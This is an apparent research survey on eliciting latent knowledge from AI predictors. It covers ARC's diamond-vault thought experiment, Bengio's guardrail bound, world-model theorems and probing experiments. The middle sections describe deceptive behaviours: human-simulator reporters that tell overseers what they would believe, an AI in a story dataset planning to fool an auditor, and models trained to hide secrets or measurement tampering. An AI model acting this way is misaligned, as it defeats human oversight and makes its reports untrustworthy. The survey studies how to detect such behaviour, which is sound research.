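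Few records state plain facts, so the predictor might not learn to use such statements properly. To prevent this, whenever somebody claims X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. When the system is in use, a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

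Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm beyond an overall limit, compared with never answering. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss and define two quantities. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. *C* limits how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Their theorem says that at every step of training,

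Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. The proof is short. The dangerous fraction is at most *C* × *R* in every band, so it is at most *C* × *R* overall. The hard part is showing that the two quantities are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

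The human simulator's errors are far from independent. It reports every undetectable theft as safe because it follows one rule, so 10,000 such errors may be almost as likely as one. Bengio and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. Their more detailed bound weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument applies to a predictor that schemes to cause some outcome. It is less reassuring about a human simulator, which needs no goal in the world and which training could favour simply because it is easier to learn.

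Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as LawZero's. Bengio and colleagues may avoid this problem, because they require an objective whose only minimum is the correct posterior probability for every query, including queries about latent variables. Training that reliably reached this minimum would favor an honest predictor over a simulator. But the guarantee depends on what the statements mean. If "the diamond is there" came to mean "people would conclude that the diamond is there", the predictor could give perfectly consistent probabilities and still be a human simulator.

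Bengio and colleagues argue that such a meaning would fit badly with measurements, paraphrases and everything else the statement has to explain. They list this as an assumption to test. In a talk the year before, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that meanings would drift, and proposed evaluations to catch it. He also said the design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the predictor might answer "unknown" when it has the answer. But with enough data and computation, he said, people could trust its confident answers. He considered that sufficient for safety, because a cautious user can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

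LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal safety case, whereas the paper itself describes "semi-formal arguments". Nobody can yet show that a trained network meets the theorem's conditions. Testers could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. Bengio and colleagues say that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice. Low-loss bands are especially difficult because networks with random parameters almost never land in one, so sampling them reveals little about what fraction of the networks in such a band would be dangerous. Methods from statistical physics might help.

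For readers who doubt the assumption about *C*, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the correct posterior, so if that posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor is safe in the limit. The result doesn't cover a predictor whose training stops earlier, and it still assumes that the statements mean what people think they mean.

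## Comparing the simplified models with what trained networks represent

Each counterexample assumes that the predictor reasons in a particular way, whether by keeping probabilities for hidden variables, deriving statements from axioms, or tracking the cells of a grid. Researchers have two ways to find out whether real networks do anything similar. They can prove that a sufficiently capable system must contain a model of its world, or they can train a network on data from a source they built and then look for a representation of that source in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input.

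### Whether capable agents must have a world model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the theorem that Friedl and colleagues later relied on. They model the environment as a causal Bayes net, whose arrows run from causes to effects. An experimenter changes the environment in many ways, tells the agent what has changed, and observes its decisions. If the agent always decides optimally, the experimenter can use these decisions to work out the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's score.

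The proof works by finding where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the camera is off and an agent scores a point for correctly saying whether the diamond is gone. A thief always gets in and takes the diamond with an unknown probability *p*. Somebody then adds a chance *q* of removing the diamond regardless of what the thief does. The diamond is gone with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, so an optimal agent switches its answer to "gone" when this passes one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.286, *p* must be 0.3. Mixing many interventions like this one recovers the whole net. A slightly suboptimal agent still reveals an approximate net, though weak causal links may be missing.

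The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover the SmartVault's planner, though it can cover a predictor that only forecasts footage. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. The agent must also do well under every mixture of changes to single variables, including changes that no training set contains. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem fails for a few finely tuned environments.

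Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped the condition that decisions have no effect. Their agents pursue goals made up of several steps. To find out how often a button opens a lock, an observer offers the agent a choice of two goals: press the button *n* times and have the lock open at most *k* times, or press it *n* times and have it open more than *k* times. A competent agent picks whichever is likelier, and the *k* at which it switches reveals the probability. If the agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in a recovered probability *P* is at most

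√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore reach this level of competence without having learned that a rare event ever happens, and tampering may well be rare in training. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

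A version of the method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use such methods to extract knowledge from an AI that understands its environment better than they do. But their theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, and the observer has to name the states to pose the goals, so there are no latent variables to ask about. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it saw only part of the state.

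*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later gave a proof for that case. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and has to do well only on average. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, a successful agent has to remember them differently. Simple bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities, because an agent that considers an event 60% likely bets the same way as one that considers it 90% likely. An observer can recover the probabilities by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various odds.

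Nayebi stresses that an agent needs only the distinctions that its tasks test. A model that predicts footage therefore has to distinguish a diamond from a photograph of one only if the two could lead to different footage later. This fits ARC's condition that the AI must know the reporter's answer is wrong. The AI may not know this if the fake is perfect in every pixel.

Nayebi also proved that if two agents pass the same tests and remember only what the tests require, each one's memory can be translated into the other's. This would be encouraging for direct translation if the predictor and people passed the same tests, but the predictor passes tests that people fail.

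### Beliefs about hidden states

To study the inside of a network, which none of these theorems describes, researchers mostly use hidden Markov models. These are Bayes nets that repeat over time. At every step, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol.

In one simple example, a process outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then repeats. Someone who joins at an unknown point and sees a 0 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random bit, so the next symbol is 1 with probability two thirds. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states. The observer updates it with each new symbol, just as the owner of the vault updates on footage.

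Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the symbols from a process with three hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates known quantities using weighted sums of the network's activations. The belief states of this process form a fractal, and the probe recovered the same fractal from the activations.

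Another of their processes has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast of the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between the forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network kept information it didn't need for its next output. We would hope for the same from a predictor whose input shows a theft, so that it still represents the theft when its next output doesn't depend on it.

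Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran the closest test of ARC's own simplified model in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each on data from three-variable Bayes nets. In each net, a parent takes one of two values with equal probability, and each of its two children independently matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the net. The transformer sees the three values in random order and predicts the next one. For one of the nets, it was never trained to infer the parent from both children.

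The correct calculation adds up the evidence from each child. If a child matches its parent 80% of the time, one child makes the odds 4 to 1, two that agree make them 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. The networks approximate this in two steps. First, one direction in the activations records only which way the evidence points, with the same strength for one child as for two that agree. A later step that rescales all the activations then amplifies the signal when two children agree. On the net where they had no practice, the networks still combined the evidence but were less confident than they should have been.

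Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the activations along this direction. The networks' forecasts for the parent and for the unseen child shifted together, by about the amounts Bayes' rule gives. So the networks use this direction much as a Bayes net uses a variable. However, a reporter that read only this direction would learn which way the evidence pointed but not how strong it was.

Small networks trained on a single process might have unusually tidy representations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open-weight language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each language model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed themselves, so the language models had probably never seen them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R²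 of 0.83 to 0.99.

A high R² can mislead, because a probe may find structure that the network doesn't use. Balcells and colleagues ran several controls:

- Shuffled or random belief states gave an R² near the bottom of the scale.
- For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more about the belief state than a forecast of the next symbol could explain. For one family, the two are equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart.
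- When they replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, the model's forecast moved to the one that the new belief implied. A random belief state didn't have this effect.
- Sequences with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high R² values in most families, so part of the fit comes from something simpler than the full belief state.

The forecasts of Qwen3.5-9B, the best-studied model, were typically about as good as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. But in most cases, a readout fitted to an intermediate layer forecast better than the model's output. The activations contained useful information that the output didn't fully reflect, which is a small-scale example of latent knowledge.

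These processes are still far simpler than ordinary language. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in a language model processing natural text. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and a test in which he altered the activations, and he describes the findings as preliminary.

The linear readouts weaken one of ARC's counterexamples, in which direct translation takes far more bits than simulating a person. Reading one probability from a layer of Qwen3.5-9B takes 4,096 weights and a constant, surely less than a model of how people interpret video would take. However, the researchers fitted their probes to the true belief states, which they could calculate because they had chosen the process. The owner of the vault has no such labels for the scenes that matter. Experiments on reporters would have to test whether a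 reporter fitted to the available labels is honest.

### Separate beliefs instead of one big table

The number of probabilities needed to track every combination of a Bayes net's variables grows quickly as variables are added. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks track every combination. They combined five independent processes into a single stream with 432 possible symbols and gave no sign that each symbol had five parts. Tracking every combination takes 242 dimensions, but tracking the five processes separately takes only 10. Although the trained network had 120 dimensions available, 11 accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations.

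The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still learned to store them separately at first, within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the separate form.

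In the four-variable net for the vault, after footage of a diamond, the chance that the diamond is gone is 2.6% and the chance that a photograph covers the lens is 5.1%. Given that footage, the diamond can be gone only if the lens is covered. A predictor that stored only the two separate probabilities would give "gone, with a clear lens" a chance of 2.4% instead of zero, and "gone, with a covered lens" only 0.13% instead of 2.6%. A perfectly honest reporter would repeat these mistakes, and a check for inconsistent answers might penalize the reporter for them.

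A vault also involves parties that react to each other, such as a thief and a security system. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simple agents that respond to each other's actions. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. Inserting a different belief about one agent moved the network's forecast about 98% of the way to what that belief implied, though this didn't work well for every pair of agents tested.

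This separation depends on how much of the behavior the network sees. When Ehrlich and colleagues merged some of the visible actions, making the record coarser, the separation could break down and the network could need more dimensions. A security camera also gives a coarse record, so a network that predicts footage may not have separate beliefs about the thief and the locks. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that *any* joint process of this kind can be described as two agents responding to each other, so the existence of such a description is weak evidence that a network uses it.

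### Reading a simulator's state and changing it

In the Game of Life test case, the predictor tracks every cell, and a translator only has to look up the object. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested a similar idea on transformers with about 25 million parameters. Some learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Others learned to predict the next frame in Rayworld, a flat world where two discs move at constant speed and an observer sees a single row of pixels.

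The researchers first checked how well a linear probe could read the simulator's state, meaning the board or the positions and speeds of the discs. Then they tried to change the state inside the network, by flipping a token's color or moving a disc, and checked whether the next prediction changed as it would in the simulator. A score of +1 means the changed part of the prediction matches the edited world, and −1 means it matches the original. They made the edit in several ways, including using the probe in reverse and using an inverse map, which learned to produce a complete set of activations for one layer from the simulator's state.

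| Environment | Probe on the network | Same probe on the raw observations | Edit with the probe | Edit with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
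| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.872 | 0.305 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 pixels | 0.886 | 0.329 | +0.21 | +0.71 |

The probe could read the state in all six cases, but editing with it worked properly only in standard Othello. Without flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's color follows from its position. The probe reads the colors perfectly, even from an untrained network, but the network doesn't need to store them separately, and attempts to change them have no effect.

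In Rayworld, the network seems to predict frames without representing the two-dimensional room. Brodjian and colleagues think that it shifts recent frames along and gradually refines a picture of the next one. The inverse map works because it writes a version of that picture. A somewhat more flexible probe could read the discs' positions almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one, except when discs sometimes vanished from view.

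A reporter that gives the discs' correct positions may therefore itself be computing them from stored pixels. It would then resemble a human simulator more than a direct translator, even though its answers were right. If the pixels in a vault were deceptive, it could be wrong in the same way as a person. This strengthens the counterexamples, because the direct translator can be simple only if the predictor has already computed what is in the room.

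Brodjian and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a network can predict accurately without storing everything the simulator does. If two histories lead to the same future observations, the network can treat them alike without losing accuracy. To make the network store more, they rendered each Rayworld frame from a new viewpoint, which they gave the network only after its internal state was fixed. With 8 pixels, the score for editing with the probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The improvement disappeared when the network had access to the whole history while drawing the frame.

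This suggests a different use for extra cameras in the vault. ARC doubted that more cameras would stop a sophisticated thief, but training a predictor to forecast views from angles it can't anticipate might make it represent the room itself. Nobody has tried this on anything like the vault, and a predictor that can reread all its input might not need to represent the room.

### Deduction and rules of thumb

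A logic engine applies the same rules to any set of axioms, so its accuracy shouldn't depend on how the problems are chosen. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with BERT, an early language model, by training it to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. It was almost perfect on new problems from the same generator, but failed to generalize when they sampled the same kind of problem differently. They showed that BERT could carry out the correct procedure with suitable parameters, but after training it relied on statistical clues instead. For example, more statements tend to follow from a longer list of rules, so "yes" is a better guess when the list is long.

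Current language models solve far harder problems than these, but this doesn't show that they resemble a logic engine. A model can write down one step at a time and read it back instead of deriving a long chain of statements internally.

The Othello network carries out something like a short deduction. The position of every token follows from the moves and the rules, and Brodjian and colleagues found that the network assembles the board in its middle layers and then works out the legal moves from it. The honest head on the logic engine looks up what the engine has already deduced, and here it would have the assembled board to look up. However, a network with eight layers can't use a separate layer for each of dozens of moves. Shai and colleagues point to earlier work in which transformers simulated step-by-step machines by breaking them into parts that the transformers could process more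 efficiently. If a network does this, the intermediate statements that a translator is meant to find may never appear.

Other studies suggest that a network may not have one consistent model of the world. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues proposed testing whether a network predicts the same futures after histories that lead to the same state, and different futures after histories that lead to different states. A network with a coherent picture of the world should do both. They trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist, and the networks became much less reliable when forced to take detours.

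In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to related physics problems, it didn't apply Newton's laws. It behaved as though it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar in 2024 when they examined how language models do simple arithmetic. The models used many neurons that each responded to a particular pattern, such as a result within a certain range, rather than one general method.

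If the knowledge of the diamond in ARC's predictor consists of many rules of thumb, as these findings suggest it might, a direct translator has to locate and combine them, which takes more bits. But if the rules disagree, the AI may not know that the diamond is gone, in which case a wrong answer doesn't count as a failure. For example, the taxi networks could identify which turns were legal in familiar places, but it is hard to say where they represented some of the streets as being.

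### What the simplified models leave out

**Superposed features.** Each variable in a Bayes net has its own node, but a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In the experiment with five processes, the network kept them nearly separate. They took up 14 dimensions when measured one at a time and 12 when measured together. Five processes fit easily into 120 dimensions, but a large language model has to store far more concepts. Overlap makes it harder to read one concept without picking up others. It hinders a human simulator less, because the predictor has to produce the footage anyway and already has a way to read it out. This makes the counterexamples somewhat stronger.

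The test cases give the predictor one model that covers everything. A real predictor might instead have many partial models, such as one set of rules for forecasting the thief and another for the camera, and use each only in some scenes. A translator trained on ordinary nights could learn to read the models that matter on those nights and miss the one that deals with tampering.

**Learned optimisation.** Training can produce a network that itself searches for plans or learns from its input as it runs. Richens and colleagues mention evidence that agents trained without an explicit world model may do some planning. The language models that Balcells and colleagues studied are a clearer case of learning from input. They had to work out from the prompt what kind of process they were seeing while tracking its hidden state. Their forecasts kept improving for the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols.

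This is a mild form of the situation that ARC expected to need new methods, where a predictor builds a new model partway through a forecast. A probe fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones, so one fixed translation wouldn't be enough. However, probes mostly carried over to new sequences from the same process, so the translation doesn't have to start again with every input. A network that searches for plans adds another danger, because it might choose its answers for their effects. Neither of the two reporters chooses answers this way, so the usual test cases don't cover this danger.

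Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so part of what they know is in that text and not in their activations at any one moment. This weakens the counterexamples if the text is complete and people can understand it. If a predictor wrote "the thief covers the lens at minute 5", people could use that to label the scene correctly, and a simulated person who had read the text would also give the right answer. The original problem returns if the text leaves out the important steps or people can't follow it.

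The table lists these gaps beside the results for each simplified model. The last column refers to the argument that training could select a human simulator even though the predictor represents the truth.

| Simplified model | Feature | In trained networks | Effect on the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes net | Probabilities for hidden states | Found in small transformers and in language models | No gap, though simple readouts weaken the argument that translation is complex |
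| Bayes net | One joint distribution over all variables | Not found where separate beliefs are enough, and often only partly found where they aren't | Weakens them by making single variables easier to read, but makes consistency checks less reliable |
| Logic engine | Intermediate conclusions | Found in Othello | No gap |
| Logic engine | Rules that work for any axioms | Not found in BERT | Weakens them where the network is only guessing |
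| Simulated world | A state that the network uses for its forecast | Found in standard Othello, not found in Rayworld | Strengthens them where it is missing, because the translator has to work out the state itself |
| Very small network | Belief states like those in larger networks | Found for simple processes, with only preliminary evidence for natural text | No gap for simple processes |
| Bayes net, logic engine and simulated world | Superposed features, which the models lack | Likely in any network with more concepts than dimensions | Strengthens them slightly |
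| All four | Many partial models, which the test cases lack | Found in networks trained on taxi routes, orbits and arithmetic | Strengthens them if the parts agree, weakens them if the AI no longer clearly knows the answer |
| All four | Learned optimisation, which the usual test cases lack | Found as learning from a prompt, with some evidence of planning | Strengthens them |
| All four | A chain of thought, which the models lack | Common in current language models | Weakens them if the text is complete and readable |

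## Testing the predicted failure on trained language models

The counterexamples and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues leave open how often training on correct labels would produce a human simulator, and it takes experiments to find out. A test case on paper turns into an experiment fairly directly:

1. Pick a question whose true answer the experimenters know, and a flawed source of answers that stands in for human judgement. The two should agree in easy scenes and differ in some others.
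2. Check that the network knows the truth in the scenes where they differ. The usual way is to train a probe there with the true labels. Its score then serves as a ceiling for other methods.
3. Hide those labels and train the reporter only on scenes where truth and judgement agree.
4. Score the reporter on the scenes where they differ.
5. Repeat with different random starting points, because a single run says little about how often training goes wrong.

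Overall accuracy would hide the failure. In the earlier vault example, the human simulator was right in 95% of all scenes but in none of the faked thefts. Some of the studies below report AUROC, the chance that a reporter scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means the reporter tends to rank false cases above true ones.

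### Searching for truth without labels

If training on human labels might produce a copy of the human, one response is to use no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a network's activations that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the network each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability *p*⁺ that the "yes" text is true and *p*⁻ that the "no" text is true, and training minimises

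(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05.

Averaged over five language models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put some wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether the models would continue the pattern. Most did not, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its activations stayed accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

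The loss does not measure truth, though. A human simulator that gives 0.99 to whatever a person would say, and 0.01 to the opposite, has a loss of 0.0001. More generally, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe outputs the value of that property and has the lowest possible loss. The probe that training finds then depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

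Researchers tested the predicted failure by adding distractions to movie reviews. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. The researchers then told the model that a character called Alice was an expert whom everybody copied, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion regardless of the review.

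This looks like a small-scale human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only check whether the same word occurs twice. Another of their experiments avoids that problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. Instead, earlier examples show that her dislike of capitalism leads her to misclassify every text about companies. Almost half of the 50 consistency probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying fairly accurate on everything else. Other label-free methods mostly gave the right topic.

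This result measures how often the failure occurs, which the theoretical analysis couldn't do, though the setting was designed to provoke it. Burns had suggested that a network would contain only a few features that look like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups and famous people believe.

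The method is a very weak form of the penalty on inconsistent answers because it compares a statement only with its negation, a check that a simulated person easily passes. These experiments did not test the more demanding checks that ARC described, which look for suspicious correlations across many scenes.

### A vault written in Python

Two years after ARC's diamond story, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a dataset of short Python programs. In each program, the vault is a list that initially holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run some code. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and makes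 the vault always report the right shine and description. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

Roger and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter language model to predict the measurements from the code. The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 kinds of action that never falsify the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones that could also use 76 harder kinds. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The researchers knew which programs these were, but the training methods didn't use that information. A reporter that only predicts the measurements can't separate these fakes from cases where the diamond is really there, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

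One of the baselines was ARC's own starting strategy, which trains on the trusted programs and hopes for the best. Others used what the network had learned by predicting measurements:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** A probe learns to recognise programs where the measurements disagree, for example where the hardness is right and the shine is wrong. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar to half-successful tampering from inside the network.
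- **Probing after erasure.** The researchers first remove the direction in the activations that reveals whether all the measurements are positive. They then train a probe on the trusted programs, and it has to find something else to use.

The second technique resembles the 2022 prize entries that penalised a reporter for containing a model of human beliefs. ARC objected that the reporter could hold the same information in a scrambled form, and erasing one direction wouldn't remove it.

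Four techniques beat the baselines on the Python vault. Roger and colleagues say in their summary that these four came close to the ceiling, but in their discussion of the results they say that none did. Results were worse on their three other datasets. In one, an AI in a short story has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the successful deceptions above the real profits. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on this dataset but stayed far from the ceiling. In another dataset, a program passes all its tests but may still be wrong. This is the most realistic of the four problems, and no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and the ceiling.

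Roger and colleagues also excluded from the Python test's final scoring any program where the diamond stays but some measurement would have been positive without it. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a reporter that detects missing diamonds from one that detects tampering. They consider either reporter good enough, since both would remove an AI's incentive to tamper. But ARC's careful robber exploited this kind of scene by tampering with the camera first and deciding later whether to steal.

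### Alice tells the truth and Bob doesn't

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the same network to produce both true answers and systematic mistakes. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and follows a wrong rule when "Bob" does. For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, or calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

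The key test is to train a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and apply it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's next output are the same, so training could produce a probe for either one. The probe that tracks the output corresponds to the human simulator.

Mallen and colleagues measure success by how much of a gap a probe recovers:

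share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the average AUROC of a probe trained on true answers in Alice's contexts, which is 0.87. The floor is 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's mistakes in his contexts. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
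| Logistic regression on "true" and "false" versions of each question | 75% |
| Difference between the average activations for true and false | 69% |
| Consistency search, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Consistency search, trained on all questions | 15% |

When the questions didn't also become harder, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. The direct translator therefore did far better than the theoretical worst case would suggest. Consistency search was supposed to have the advantage of needing no labels, but it did worst when it had access to all the questions, including those nobody could label. Results also varied a lot between datasets. The best method recovered 92% of the gap when telling positive reviews from negative ones, and 40% on science questions.

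Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that still carried nearly all of the signal, which helped. This choice roughly corresponds to ARC's penalty on variables that the predictor computes late. ARC's counterexample to that penalty requires a predictor that can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true, and Bob's rules weren't designed to create that situation. All the probes were also linear, which very strictly limits their complexity and computing time, but no experiment here varied those limits to test whether they explained the results.

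The researchers also tested a simple anomaly detector. They fitted a bell curve to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged new cases that lay far from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did clearly worse on the datasets where the model had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob, even though his name appeared there too, which suggests that it was not merely responding to the name.

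### When something else stands out more than truth

Movie reviews and sums are convenient because truth is often the most obvious difference between answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets where it isn't. They compared label-free methods with easy-to-hard generalisation, ARC's starting strategy, in which a probe learns from labels on a simple task (here, comparing the sizes of numbers) and then judges something harder.

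The researchers took math problems with one right and one wrong solution, picked one of the two at random, and added a statement that a character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to the chosen solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The reporters' answers therefore shifted somewhat towards a person's opinion, and much less in response to irrelevant formatting.

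The effect was stronger on a set of political statements. Each statement was labeled for accuracy and, independently, for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except one family of ensembles gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels.

Canavan and colleagues also tested rare failures by training the methods on computer commands that were 99% or 100% harmless, then asking them to pick out malicious ones. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those commands in training, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no true answer, as about math. The owner of a vault would want a reporter to distinguish "the diamond is there" from "the predictor can't determine this".

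Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining the consistency loss with easy labels would remove the misleading features, or that an ensemble of many probes would contain a good one. Both methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a distracting feature stands out less. Canavan and colleagues tried this in a few of their settings and found no reason to change their conclusions.

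Even a probe trained on lies may learn something narrower than lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test in which a model is told to pretend to be dishonest and then shown both true and false statements. Many lie-detecting probes failed to generalize to this test.

### Reporters that answer in ordinary language

A probe answers only one question, whereas ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question. The closest thing to that reporter so far is an activation oracle, a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.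 Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

They then applied the oracles to models fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. Given activations from one of them, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. For another model, which secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had never seen activations from a model fine-tuned to keep a secret, so they did generalise beyond their training, though they still failed to name the word about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer when they have little evidence.

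An oracle can also succeed in the wrong way, by reconstructing the text that the model was processing and answering as any reader of that text would, instead of reading the model's knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this mainly as a problem for evaluation, because the answers can look equally good. In ARC's terms, such an oracle is a human simulator that works from text instead of camera footage.

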